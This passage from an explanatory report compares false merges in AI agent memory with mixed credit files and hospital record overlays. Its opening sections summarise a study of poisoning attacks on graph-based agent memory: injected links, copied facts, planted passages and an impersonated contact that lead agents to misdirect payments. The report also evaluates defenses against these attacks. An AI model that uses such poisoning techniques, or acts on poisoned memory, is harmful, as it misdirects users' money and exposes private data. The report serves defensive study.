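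To test whether this affected an agent's actions, the researchers gave an agent a tool that recorded payments in a test ledger. They counted only payments that the agent had made correctly before the attack. The links misdirected 22 of 499 payments (4.4%). When a compromised agent wrote the links to a shared memory, they misdirected 14 of 132 (10.6%). The June version had reported 28 and 17 for these two tests. Checking the source of each retrieved passage stopped none of the wrong payments.

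Changing which passages are selected often does no harm, because the correct passage may still be among the five selected. On LoCoMo's two-person conversations, the strongest version of the attack changed nearly every selection but lowered the share of correct answers only from 30.3% to 27.8%. The agent had answered most of those questions wrongly before the attack, so it had few correct answers to lose.

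### Which tests involved merging

None of the revised experiments falsely merged two people or two companies. The payment tests used ordinary links between entities and passages, with no merges or synonym links. The researchers inserted those links into HippoRAG 2's graph themselves because the system accepts only text. The payment figures therefore show how such links affect the system's ranking, but not what an outsider could do to an unmodified copy.

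| System | What the attacker added | Result without a defense |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Direct links between entities and passages | 22 of 499 payments misdirected, and 14 of 132 in a shared memory |
| HippoRAG 2 | Short passages of text | 8 of 140 correct answers became wrong |
| Graphiti | Copies of facts that the victim had already stored | 70% of 66 correct answers became wrong |
| Graphiti | One message contradicting a stored fact | 64% of 66 correct answers became wrong |

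In the Graphiti test with copied facts, the system merged identical facts rather than different entities. One of Graphiti's ranking methods prefers facts that many source messages mention. When a program submits an exact copy of a stored fact, Graphiti merges the copy into the original and counts another mention. By resubmitting a median of five true facts, the attacker pushed the correct one out of the top ten on 83% of the questions tested. The test covered only the 162 of 430 questions where ten copies or fewer would be enough, so this rate does not apply to all 430.

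Zep's hosted service may be less vulnerable to this attack. Zep's guide to open-source Graphiti describes a check for duplicates that runs automatically whenever a program adds a fact, but the hosted service doesn't run that check by default. According to Zep's *Searching the Graph*, a developer who wants to rank facts by mentions must supply a list of the source messages to count. A list limited to trusted sources would exclude the attacker's copies.

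Fei and colleagues also tried to exploit synonym links by inventing names that resembled both a starting entity and an entity that the attacker wanted the agent to find. HippoRAG 2 linked the two entities through the invented name in 29 of 200 attempts. With the researchers' defense running, none of these links caused a hidden change in the results.

A false merge might well have the same effect as an added link. If the memory combined Maya with M. Chen of Calder Freight, walks from her node could reach Calder's address even if no attacker had added a link. The misdirected payments are not evidence of how often that would happen.

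### What makes a retrieval method exposed

Fei and colleagues classify a retrieval method based on its code. A method is exposed if added links, or a limit on how much the software retrieves, can change which records it considers, or if a record's score can keep rising as someone adds links. Otherwise it is closed, because the text alone determines the candidates and the links can change their scores only by a limited amount.

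They applied this test to ten methods in five systems and then attacked each one. All ten behaved as they had predicted.

| System | Exposed | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Personalized PageRank | Search by meaning, for questions that match no entity |
| Graphiti | Ranking by number of mentions | Ranking by distance from a chosen node; combined keyword and meaning search |
| Mem0, former graph version | Search of graph relations | Search by meaning |
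| Microsoft GraphRAG | Summaries of groups of entities; local search | – |
| LightRAG | – | Local search |

Graphiti's ranking by distance uses links, but attackers can't exploit it by adding more. Graphiti first picks candidate facts by keyword and meaning, then ranks those directly connected to a chosen node, such as the user, ahead of the rest. An added link can't bring in a new candidate, or move a fact closer to the user if it is already one step away. On 392 of 430 questions, every candidate was already one step away. Adding ten links did not change the top ten facts for any of the 430 questions.

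That protection has limits, because a closed method can still give connected facts a small advantage, which could decide between two nearly equal facts. The test also added links without merging anyone into the user's node, and such a merge could change which facts are one step away.

GraphRAG's local search is easier to manipulate. It ranks each entity's passages by how many relations cite them, then retrieves them in that order until it reaches a fixed text limit. Adding one relation that cited a wrong passage brought that passage into the results on 63% of questions.

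An attacker can also exploit GraphRAG's group summaries by linking an entity to members of another group, which causes the software to move the entity into that group. The researchers did this with ordinary conversation on graphs that Graphiti had built. In one conversation, a speaker says, "Apparently Prius and cabin go hand in hand now." The resulting link caused the car to move from a group of 60 entities to a group of three, so a question about the other speaker's car retrieved the wrong summary. The researchers targeted 60 entities in total, using three such messages for each, and moved half of them.

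### AuthSelect and the rule that replaced it

The June version proposed a defense called AuthSelect. It removes the links that the system can't authenticate, runs the retrieval again, and accepts the original result only if the new one is the same. In Maya's case, the original retrieval finds her job and Calder's address, but without the tool's link it finds her job and Northgate's address. AuthSelect therefore rejects the original result, and the agent does not act on it.

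This needs a second search for every protected question. The extra time would probably be small, since the later defense needed one filtered search of about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds on HippoRAG 2. Rejecting useful results is likely to be a bigger problem, because an honest colleague's links can also change what the agent finds, and AuthSelect can't distinguish them from an attacker's if neither set is authenticated. An attacker could also block an action by adding a link that changes the result.

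The revised study uses the own-records rule instead. When the software searches on behalf of one party, it counts another party's link only if the link touches a record the other party wrote. The tool's link joins Maya to a passage by the studio's owner, so the search ignores it and finds Northgate's address again. If a colleague writes a message about Maya, the links from that message still count, and anyone who checks the retrieved message can see who wrote it.

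This rule protects a property that Fei and colleagues call selection integrity. A writer may influence someone else's results only through the writer's own records, and only in proportion to those records' scores. For Personalized PageRank with α = 0.5, they proved that adding links can change the total scores of other people's records by at most four times the sum of the attacker's linked records' scores before and after the links are added.

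They compared the rule with other defenses on 694 LoCoMo questions, treating one speaker as the victim and the other as the attacker. Answering more than half of the questions required something the other speaker had said.

| Defense | Share of needed records found, no attack | Questions with a correct record in the top five, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Reject everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
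| Remove all the other speaker's links | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop retrieved records within two steps of a suspicious link | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

The two columns measure different things, since a question may need several records. Dropping records near a suspicious link did worse than having no defense, even though the researchers told the software which links to suspect. The attacker had attached those links to the entities in the question, so the software also dropped the victim's correct records about them. In the studio's memory, one bad link to Maya could make this defense drop every correct record about her.

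The own-records rule prevented every misdirected payment in both tests, but left one wrong answer in each of the two Graphiti attacks. In other tests, where the other party had written passages that connected the victim's facts, the rule reduced the share of needed records retrieved by up to 3.2 percentage points. It also requires a record of who wrote each link and who caused each change, such as adding an end date to a fact. Fei and colleagues found that Graphiti did not store whose message had ended a fact, although Zep (2026) describes recording the message responsible.

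### How much to trust a merged entity

The June version also had a rule that a merged entity inherits the lowest trust level of its evidence. If an unknown sender's message helped join M. Chen to Maya, the agent would trust the combined entity no more than it trusts that sender. The merge then could not make an outsider's claim a basis for paying an invoice.

The revised experiments do not implement this rule. They assign each link to the writer of the text it came from, and treat merging a mention into an existing entity as adding no link. The own-records rule would therefore probably miss some forced merges. If an outsider's message leads the software to put the owner's later messages about Marcus on Maya's node, the links from those messages belong to the owner, and the search would count them in full.

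Zep lets the developer choose whether at least one of a merged entity's sources must be verified or all of them must be. Requiring all of them works much like the lowest-trust rule. Zep suggests this for a patient's consent to a procedure, where acting on a false record would be dangerous. For an allergy, it recommends requiring only one verified source, because ignoring a real allergy would be worse than acting on a false record of one.

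Always using the lowest trust level could also help an attacker. If any mention counts as evidence, a stranger could lower the trust level of Maya's whole record by sending one message about her. The agent might then refuse to use her correct address. Keeping a separate trust level for each fact and for the merge itself would limit the damage and help the operator undo the merge later if necessary.

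### What an attacker can still do

In the June version, an attacker who could only add text failed to steer the selection. In the revised experiments, adding text was sometimes enough. The attacker wrote a short passage about each starting entity, and HippoRAG 2 extracted the links itself. On 36.5% of 200 questions, this changed the results without adding any of the attacker's passages to them. Passages of the same form about unrelated entities changed nothing.

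These passages did less harm, turning eight of 140 correct answers wrong. In six of those cases, the agent had read none of the attacker's text. With the own-records rule, four answers were still wrong, but each time the agent had read one of the attacker's passages, which a check on sources could find.

An attacker who knows the rule can also write many records that mention Maya. Walks from her node then mostly go to those records and back, so fewer reach the facts the agent needs. Fei and colleagues calculated that on LoCoMo this could remove the correct record from the results for at most 9.7% of questions. Reaching that limit took thousands of records, more than the whole conversation contained. For about three quarters of the affected questions, something the attacker had said also appeared in the top five.

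The proven limit applies to each writer separately, so someone with many accounts could have more influence than the limit allows one account. The rule also doesn't protect against harmful links from a trusted writer. A studio might treat the agent that organizes its shared memory as the owner, because otherwise the search would ignore many of that agent's useful links. If an attacker took over that agent, the search would also count its harmful links in full.

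## Credit files: mixed records and invented people

US credit bureaus have dealt with false and forced merges for decades. They take in facts about people from thousands of outside companies, decide whose file each fact belongs in, and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers.

The three national credit bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, reported in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) that each had files on more than 200 million adults and received updates on over 1.3 billion accounts a month from about 10,000 companies. People generally don't choose to be in these files, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023). Maya Chen likewise didn't choose to be in the design studio's memory.

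### How an account finds its file

In 2003, Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether credit bureaus should have to match more details before releasing a report. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Sections 318 and 319* (2004) describes how the bureaus matched accounts at the time. The exact rules were trade secrets, and the bureaus have probably changed them since.

When a lender reported a new account, the bureau first cleaned the details, for example by standardizing the address and correcting "Smkth" to "Smith". Its software then compared them with existing files. If a file matched well enough, the software added the account to it and checked whether the enlarged file now matched any others. If no file matched well enough, the software opened a new one and kept checking whether it belonged with an older file.

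Credit bureaus couldn't always match records by Social Security number, because lenders included one in fewer than 90% of the records they sent. Studies of unemployment insurance records suggested that between 0.5% and 4% of the Social Security numbers in them contained errors. The last digit of a credit card number is calculated from the others, so most typing errors produce an invalid number. Social Security numbers have no such check, so a single wrong digit can produce someone else's number. In one court case, TransUnion had sent out a man's report together with that of his brother, who had the same first initial and a Social Security number that differed by one digit.

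The bureaus therefore accepted partial matches. If seven or eight of the nine digits agreed and the other details were close enough, the software could treat the records as one person's. This happened 1% to 2% of the time. If all nine digits matched but nothing else did, the bureaus kept separate files for what looked like two people using the same number.

#### What an exact-match rule would cost

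Congress had suggested requiring an exact match on first name, last name, address, ZIP code and Social Security number. The FTC expected this to prevent nearly all new cases of two people's accounts ending up in one file. But the credit bureaus estimated that they would have to withhold at least half of the reports they were then supplying. A milder rule already applied in California, where a retailer could get a report only if three identifying details matched. The bureaus estimated that over 10% of retailers' requests there produced no report as a result. Both estimates come from the bureaus, which had a commercial reason to oppose stricter rules.

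The number of matching fields is also a poor guide to identity. In one of the FTC's examples, two records for an Eli Whitney share a first name, last name, address, ZIP code and phone number, but the middle initials differ and the birthdates are 27 years apart, so these are probably a father and son. In another example, the records for "Thomas Edison" and "Edison Thomas" match exactly only on street address and city, and their birthdates are ten months apart. They are probably the same person, because someone could easily have reversed the name and entered the wrong date.

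The bureaus tested any change to their matching rules by running the old and new versions on the same real data. Where the results differed, people judged which was right. An agent developer could do the same before changing a merge threshold, and would need to examine only the pairs whose outcome changed.

### How two people's debts end up in one file

The credit industry calls a false merge a mixed file and a false split a fragmented file. Relatives with the same name and address are especially easy to mix up when a credit application leaves out a suffix such as "Jr." Neo4j's memory software is designed to remove that suffix.

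A mixed file tends to get worse. Suppose the software puts an account belonging to John B. Smith of Maple Street into the file of John A. Smith of Oak Lane. The Maple Street address becomes part of John A.'s file, so John B.'s next account is more likely to match that file too. The FTC described this as a "snowball" effect in 2004. Much later, Han and colleagues measured something similar in language models.

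The bureaus preferred fragmented files for this reason. Their software could search for fragments and join them later, but it was hard to write a program to find and separate mixed files. One bureau typically had more than 1.5 times as many files as there were consumers.

The FTC gives an example of how later data can repair such a split. John Doe moves from New York to St. Louis and applies for credit with only his name and new address. The bureau can't tell which of its many John Does he is, so it opens a second file. Later his credit card company reports the new address along with his Social Security number and card number, which are also in his New York file. The software then has enough evidence to merge the two files. Until then, lenders who use the new file can't see his good payment history.

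However, lenders may prefer mixed files. A lender often loses much more when a borrower defaults than it earns when one repays, so it may want to see every debt that could belong to an applicant. If the debt is someone else's, the mistake harms the applicant. The studio's owner could similarly prefer a briefing on M. Chen with a few extra facts to one with gaps, because it might seem safer, even if those facts are Maya's secrets.

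By contrast, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and gives people the right to see their files and dispute errors.

### What the accuracy studies measured

No one knows how many files are mixed. In an early study, the Consumer Federation of America examined 1,545 credit applications for which the bureaus had returned at least three reports. For 155 of them, the bureaus had returned at least one extra report. Some of the extra reports belonged to the wrong person, some were fragments filed under another version of the applicant's name, and some mixed the applicant's accounts with a stranger's.

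Congress also ordered the FTC to conduct a longer study of accuracy. In its 2004 plan, the FTC proposed having an expert go through all three bureaus' reports with each participant. The expert would clear up misunderstandings, such as a store card listed under the name of the bank that runs it. Participants would then dispute the remaining errors, and the researchers would check whether the corrections changed their credit scores.

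The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2013) found that one in five participants had an error on at least one credit report. That figure includes errors such as a wrong balance, so it isn't the rate of mixed files.

The bureaus had estimated how often disputes uncovered a mixed file by counting those that did. Their estimates ranged from less than 0.2% of disputes at one bureau to almost 5% at another. If those rates applied to all eight million times that consumers contacted the bureaus to dispute something in 2011, there would be anywhere from under 16,000 to nearly 400,000 mixed files. The FTC couldn't tell whether some bureaus had more mixed files or just classified disputes differently.

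Complaints don't settle the question either, because people who complain aren't a random sample and complaints about credit reporting cover much more than matching. According to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025), the share of complaints to the CFPB that concern credit reporting rose from 46% in 2016 to over 90% in 2024. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Reporting Agencies* lists matching data to the wrong person as one of several causes of errors.

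### Getting two people separated

Someone with a mixed file has to get a copy, find the accounts that aren't theirs and dispute them. In 2011, consumers disputed between 32 and 38 million items. The bureaus settled about 15% of account disputes themselves and passed the rest to the lenders through an automated system. The CFPB found that this system reduced each complaint to one or two numeric codes, with an explanation in words in only 26% of cases. The bureaus generally didn't forward the documents people mailed in as proof.

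This process is better at correcting a wrong balance than a debt listed in the wrong person's file. If John A. disputes John B.'s unpaid loan, the lender can check its records and correctly confirm that a John Smith owes the money. The mistake is that the bureau linked the loan to John A.'s file, and the lender may not be able to see that link.

A successful dispute may not last, because the lender keeps sending monthly updates about John B.'s loan. Unless the bureau blocks them, the same matching rule can put the loan back. The law requires bureaus to prevent this, but the CFPB lists the return of deleted items among the causes of errors. An agent could repeat a false merge in the same way. If someone moves the Calder Freight job off Maya's node but the memory has no record that she and M. Chen are different people, the agent may merge them again when the next message from Calder arrives.

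After a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general, the bureaus tightened their rules for public records. From July 2017, a record could go into a credit report only if it included a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a birthdate. By one estimate, only 3% of court records had a Social Security number. Starting in April 2018, the bureaus dropped all civil judgments and tax liens, leaving bankruptcies as the only public records in credit reports. This kept judgments out of the wrong person's report, but lenders also lost the judgments that the bureaus had matched correctly.

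### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*: matching on names alone

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a TransUnion credit report, which came with an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan wouldn't sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name.

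TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although it had birthdates and other details that could have ruled out many false matches. Ramirez asked for his file the next day, and TransUnion sent a copy without the alert. It notified him of the alert in a separate letter. Someone who checked only the first mailing could have found nothing to dispute.

In a similar earlier case, TransUnion flagged Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, as a possible match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that matching on names alone did not meet the law's accuracy standard.

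Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded each of them $7,337.30, more than $60 million in total, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of these people, but not on the other 6,332, during the seven months covered by the case.

In the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a majority of five justices held that only the 1,853 could seek damages in federal court over the careless matching. They reasoned that the others had suffered no concrete harm, because a false alert that nobody outside the company sees is like an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. At the reduced award of about $4,921 each, the 1,853 would receive $9.1 million in total. The four dissenting justices thought Congress had given all 8,185 the right to sue.

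The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the law and ruled only on who could sue for damages, so the decision did not approve name-only matching. The majority also didn't decide how many details a bureau must compare, and it left open the possibility of a court order to prevent imminent harm.

The comparison with a letter in a drawer fits an alert that sits in a file without affecting anything else, but it doesn't fit every false merge. A stranger's address in a mixed file can cause more of the stranger's accounts to be added before anyone requests a report. A false merge in an agent's memory can likewise alter other stored facts before anyone asks about either person.

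#### The CFPB's opinion and its withdrawal

Five months after the ruling, the CFPB took a position on the question the court had left open, advising in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that a company that matches on names alone isn't using reasonable procedures. One court had estimated that more than 125,000 people in the United States are called David Smith. If one of them were on the Treasury list, an alert based only on the name would be wrong for all the others.

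The risk also differs between ethnic groups. In the 2010 census, 26 last names covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for the non-Hispanic white population. A rule that treats every name alike will therefore produce more false matches for Hispanic people. The same study found similar clustering among Asian and Black people.

A name and one other detail may not be enough to identify a person. In 2019, the CFPB settled a case against a company that had matched criminal records to job applicants, sometimes using only a name and either a birthdate or an address. As the voter rolls show, a common name and a birthdate often belong to more than one person.

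The CFPB withdrew the opinion on May 12, 2025, and it remained on the agency's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* in June 2026. The withdrawal didn't change the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the 2010 court decision, so companies that match on names alone can still face lawsuits. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published advice on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

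### Fraud against the matching rules

The bureaus also deal with people who want a particular match to succeed or fail. The table lists the main types of error and fraud with the corresponding terms for agent memory.

| In a credit bureau | What happens | In an agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed file | The bureau puts two people's accounts in one file | False merge |
| Fragmented file | The bureau spreads one person's accounts over several files | False split |
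| Identity theft | A thief borrows under a real person's details, and the debt goes into that person's file | Forced merge |
| File segmentation | A borrower changes some details so that old debts stay in another file | Forced split |
| Synthetic identity fraud | Someone combines real and invented details, and the bureau opens a file for a person who doesn't exist | A canonical entity with nobody behind it |

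In identity theft, the matching software works as intended. The thief gives a lender the victim's name, birthdate and Social Security number, the lender reports the unpaid loan under those details, and the bureau matches them to the victim's file. More careful matching wouldn't help, because the details are the victim's.

The Social Security number makes this easier because, as the FTC explained, companies use it both to identify people and to check that applicants are who they claim to be. Many companies need to know the number to match records, but it can prove identity only if it is secret. A bank avoids this conflict by giving each customer an account number, which its staff can see, and a PIN, which they can't.

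Strict matching would make it easier to hide bad debts by starting a new credit file, which is called file segmentation. If the bureaus had to match the address exactly before adding an account, a person could do this by renting a post office box. Lenders who expected more of these files would become warier of anyone with a short credit history, including honest people.

#### How a bureau comes to have a file on nobody

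Synthetic identity fraud exploits the bureaus' willingness to open new files. It generally develops in these stages:

1. Someone applies for credit with details that don't all belong to one person, such as a real Social Security number and an invented name.
2. The bureau looks for a file. The number may appear in one, but the other details don't match, so the software treats the applicant as someone else. The lender sees no credit history and will often refuse.
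3. The bureau opens a file for the new set of details anyway, as it did for John Doe after his move.
4. If some lender later approves an account, its monthly reports go into that file. Regular payments make the invented person look like a reliable borrower.
5. Other lenders trust the file and offer larger loans. The borrower eventually takes the money and stops paying, and the lenders have nobody to pursue.

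An invented person's credit file looks more convincing than its evidence justifies. The bureau knows only that lenders have reported on the person, and each lender may be relying on the file that earlier lenders helped create. But the bureau can't refuse to open files for people it doesn't recognize, because every real borrower starts without one.

An agent's memory can acquire an invented person in much the same way. A stranger might write to the studio as "Daniel Reyes, accounts manager at Calder Freight". The software finds no match in memory and creates a node. After several routine messages, the node has a job, a phone number and links to real colleagues, all supplied by the stranger. If the stranger then sends new bank details as Reyes, the agent may treat them as coming from an established contact. A stricter merge threshold wouldn't help, since the software hasn't merged Reyes with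 anyone.

The real owner of a Social Security number may have trouble discovering that someone else is using it. The FTC described a mortgage fraud in Utah in which people used their own names with other people's numbers. The bureaus kept separate files for what appeared to be different people, so the numbers' owners couldn't see the second file or dispute its contents. The FTC thought the owners would not ordinarily be harmed, because the bureaus don't release a credit report based on a number alone. But if the software later mistook the second file for a fragment of the owner's and merged the two, a fraudulent debt could end up in the owner's file.

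Losses are hard to count because an unpaid loan to an invented borrower looks much like any other bad debt, and the named borrower doesn't exist to report the fraud.

#### False reports from a supposed lender

Some fraudsters pose as lenders. The CFPB describes a supposed credit repair company that registers with a bureau as a data source, then reports fictitious loans to its clients as repaid on time. This lets it add good history directly to real people's files, much as a connected tool can make a structural write to an agent's graph.

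The bureaus try to screen out such companies by inspecting their offices, business licenses and records, and they generally require at least 100 to 200 active accounts. They also check incoming data for contradictions, such as a new balance on a closed account. But they don't ask consumers to confirm that an account is theirs, so a company that has passed the screening can get false data accepted if the data is consistent.

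### Asking the authority that issued the number

An invented combination of details may fool a credit bureau because the bureau has only what lenders have sent it. The Social Security Administration issues Social Security numbers and has a record of who holds each one. In 2018 Congress told the agency to let financial companies check applicants' details electronically, and in 2020 the agency launched electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV).

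With the applicant's consent, a lender submits a name, birthdate and Social Security number. The service returns a yes or no for whether all three match the Social Security Administration's records, and also indicates whether the number's owner has died. A real number with an invented name should therefore return a "no", however long the credit history under that name. A fraudster can't easily add false information to the agency's records, unlike other lenders' reports.

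The service covers only part of the problem:

- **Who can use it.** It is open to enrolled financial institutions and companies that work for them. A design studio couldn't use it to check a new contact, and it doesn't cover people without a Social Security number.
- **What it checks.** It doesn't verify an address, a phone number or an employer. It also can't show that the applicant is the person the details describe.
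- **When it helps.** A check on a new application doesn't remove false files that already exist, or separate two real people whose accounts a bureau has mixed.

It therefore does little against ordinary identity theft. A thief with the victim's correct name, birthdate and number gets the same "yes" as the victim. In the Fellegi–Sunter model, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. To tell the two apart, the lender needs other evidence, such as proof that the applicant controls a phone or an account the real person set up earlier.

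A "no" can also be a false alarm. Someone who has married and changed their name may not have told the Social Security Administration, just as some new citizens hadn't updated the records behind the SAVE checks on voters. If 50 of 10,000 applicants were synthetic and the service caught them all, but 2% of the honest applicants had outdated records, the lender would get 249 negative answers, of which 199 (about 80%) would concern real people. Refusing all 249 would stop the fraud but turn away about four honest applicants for every synthetic one, so the lender would do better to ask for documents first.

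The studio's agent could use the same approach on a smaller scale by checking with whoever issued an identifier. Calder Freight can confirm whether it employs a Daniel Reyes, provided the studio calls a number it already had, not the one in Reyes's email. Northgate can confirm that an address in its own email system belongs to Maya Chen. Neither company could show who wrote a particular message, because someone may have broken into the account. They also couldn't confirm whether Maya Chen of Northgate and M. Chen of Calder are the same person unless one of the companies knew about the other job.

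## Hospital records: wrong merges and how they are undone

A mixed or fragmented credit file can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, but the same two kinds of error in hospital records can injure a patient. A duplicate is a false split, in which one patient has two records, and a doctor may open the one that doesn't mention an allergy. In an overlay, one record contains two patients' data, and a doctor may treat one of them based on the other's test results. An overlay has the same effect as a false merge, even when it begins with a clerk opening the wrong record.

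### How duplicates arise

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (2026) cites an estimate that human error at the registration desk causes up to 92% of duplicate patient records. Frank Danza, an executive at a large health system, explained in Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?* (2019) that a busy registrar who finds 50 patients with the same common name may open a new record and leave someone else to sort it out later.

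Harris Health System in Houston had 2,488 records for "Maria Garcia" in 2016, and 231 of them shared a birthdate. Undark took this as a sign that some belonged to the same woman. But if 2,488 different women had birthdates spread evenly over 80 years, about 200 of them would share a birthdate with another by chance. The 231 records may therefore include few duplicates, and merging them all would create many overlays.

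Across all names at five healthcare organizations, between 0.16% and 15.47% of records matched another on first name, last name and birthdate. In a US file of more than 85 million people, only about 1.2% shared all three with someone else, so an organization with a rate near 15% almost certainly has many duplicate records.

True duplicates often differ, too. Among 398,939 confirmed pairs from ten states, 95% differed in at least one of six basic fields. Social Security numbers differed in 53% of pairs and birthdates in only 6%. In more than half of the pairs with different Social Security numbers, one record had no number at all, and many others contained a placeholder such as 999-99-9999. Software that treats a blank or a placeholder as a conflict will leave many duplicates unmerged. The true rate of differences is probably even higher, because matching software had to find these pairs before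 anyone could confirm them.

### Whether duplicates harm patients

*Double trouble*, which BMJ Group published in February 2026, compared 1,698 hospital patients who had duplicate records with 4,388 similar patients who didn't. All were adults at 12 hospitals in one US health system. Of the patients with duplicates, 11% died in the hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others, and 46% needed intensive care, compared with 19%. Patients with duplicates stayed an average of 101 hours, and the others 74.

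The researchers suggest that doctors may have missed allergies or medical history, or lost time switching between records. But they couldn't adjust for how many diagnoses patients had or how often they had received care before, and both probably matter. *Epidemiology of Patient Record Duplication* (2025) examined 3,018,413 patients at an urban medical center and found that people with more chronic illness and more visits were more likely to have a duplicate record. Very sick people may therefore be more likely both to have two records and to die. An emergency could also cause the duplicate, if a patient arrives unconscious and staff have to open a new record.

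The same study found that Hispanic patients had 48% higher odds of having a duplicate record than non-Hispanic patients, and Black patients had 35% higher odds than white patients, so any harm from duplicates falls more heavily on Hispanic and Black patients.

### Why an overlay is harder to notice

A search for similar names and birthdates can find both records in a duplicate pair, but an overlay leaves a single record that looks complete, with no second record to compare it with.

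Wrong merges cause only some overlays. According to Proffitt's *Overlays*, they usually happen when a registrar selects the wrong patient, changes the name or other basic details to match the person at the desk, and adds a new visit. A search for the original patient's name may then no longer find their record. In its staff training, Alberta Health Services compares an overlay to writing in the wrong paper chart, but warns that the electronic error is harder to find and correct.

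Other systems may have copied the mistake by the time anyone notices. Health IT Answers' *Overlays* describes errors that stay hidden until a patient is hurt, a bill is wrong or private information reaches the wrong person. Both articles on overlays come from a company that cleans up patient records, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. But the Veterans Health Administration's *Master Patient Index* (2008), a staff brochure, calls an edit "catastrophic" if it turns one patient's record into another's, and gives repairing such edits the highest priority. It lists poorly reviewed merges among the most common causes.

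Nobody has a good count of overlays. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) pointed out that counting the duplicates in a system doesn't show how many records staff have merged wrongly. Greer (2020), in *Patient Matching Errors and Associated Safety Events*, reported a preliminary error rate of about 1% at one institution, or more than 700 patients, but didn't separate overlays from duplicates.

### Reviewing a merge that nobody can reverse

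US veterans' hospitals put most of their effort into preventing wrong merges. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Duplicate Record Merge* (1998), a manual last revised in September 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. **Find a pair.** A central database compares patients' identifying details, and specialists review the uncertain pairs. It sends likely duplicates to the hospital that holds both records.
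2. **Compare identities.** A reviewer decides whether the records belong to one patient, belong to two, or don't contain enough information to tell. If there is only one patient, the reviewer chooses which record will survive.
3. **Compare treatment.** If both records contain laboratory, pharmacy or radiology data, a reviewer from that department checks it. Any of these reviewers can stop the merge.
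4. **Wait and approve.** The pair goes through two waiting periods, each five days by default, with a separate approval between them.
5. **Save and merge.** The hospital should print a summary of both records. The software also saves a copy of them as it carries out the merge.

Clinical review can distinguish two patients who share a name and birthdate. For example, a pharmacist might notice that their combined medicines make no sense for one person.

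The software suggests keeping the record with more data, much as Cognee's clean-up job keeps the best-connected node and deletes the others. The manual warns reviewers not to assume that the fuller record is the right one.

During the merge, the software fills blank fields in the surviving record with values from the other record. If both records have a value for a field, it keeps the surviving record's value unless a reviewer has chosen otherwise. After a wrong merge, one patient's phone number could end up in another patient's record and look as if it had always been there.

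Before the merge, the reviewer sees an on-screen warning that it cannot be undone automatically. The saved copy is kept for the archive, because changes to the database's structure make it difficult to restore.

When a reviewer finds that two patient records belong to different people, the software adds the pair to a national "do not link" file so that later searches won't suggest it again.

### One overlay from merge to repair

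Suppose a hospital treats two women named Maria Garcia who were born on the same day. Their middle names, Elena and Teresa, are missing from their records.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the patients |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Staff merge Teresa's record into Elena's. | Both women now have one record. |
| March 20 | Teresa tells a nurse about a severe reaction to penicillin, and the nurse records an allergy. | Elena appears to have the allergy too. |
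| April 8 | Elena has an infection. Her doctor sees the allergy and prescribes a second-choice antibiotic. | Elena gets a less suitable drug because of Teresa's allergy. |
| April 22 | Elena tells a pharmacist that penicillin has never harmed her. The pharmacist deletes the allergy. | Teresa loses the warning that protects her. |
| May 6 | Teresa asks about a prescription that she never received, and staff discover the merge. | Both women need their records back. |

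The pharmacist's correction on April 22 is the most dangerous step, even though everything Elena said was true. Correcting one fact in an overlay can make the record safer for one patient and more dangerous for the other.

Restoring the records from March 3 would give each woman her old file, but it wouldn't restore the allergy, because Teresa didn't report it until March 20. Staff have to review every entry added after the merge and decide which patient it belongs to. They also need the deleted entries, or they won't know to put the allergy back in Teresa's file.

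Each entry therefore needs a source. If the record contains only "allergic to penicillin", staff have to ask both women. If it also lists the source as a patient's report at a particular clinic on March 20, they can check the phone or insurance number that the clinic took that day and identify Teresa.

Sorting the entries by owner doesn't identify decisions that relied on the other patient's data. The antibiotic was Elena's prescription, so it stays in her record, but her doctor chose it because of Teresa's allergy. To find it, staff need a list of decisions made since March 3 and the information behind each one. The veterans' hospitals print their summaries to show what data doctors had when they made earlier decisions, but those summaries stop at the merge, so they wouldn't show what Elena's doctor saw on April 8.

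A complete repair would therefore involve several steps:

1. Stop staff from adding to the merged record.
2. Recreate the two patients' separate records.
3. Use the source of each later entry, including deleted ones, to assign it to the right patient.
4. Review every decision made since the merge, for both patients.
5. Tell the pharmacies, laboratories and insurers that received copies.
6. Record that the two patients are different people.

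A correction checklist from HealthTrust, which recruits hospital staff, includes both patients' names, birthdates and record numbers, which patient is the correct one, and the visit to move, if known. This may be enough to correct a single visit filed in the wrong record, but the checklist doesn't include what doctors decided after reading the misfiled information.

The design studio would face the same work after separating Maya from M. Chen. Moving the Calder address back to M. Chen's node wouldn't recall a contract the agent had already sent there. Because an agent may act dozens of times a day, even a brief false merge could leave many messages, payments and new memories to check.

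### What the work costs

Some organizations limit who can merge records because merged records are so hard to separate. WesternU, a health sciences university, tells its staff that this is why OCHIN, which supplies its records system, lets few users merge records.

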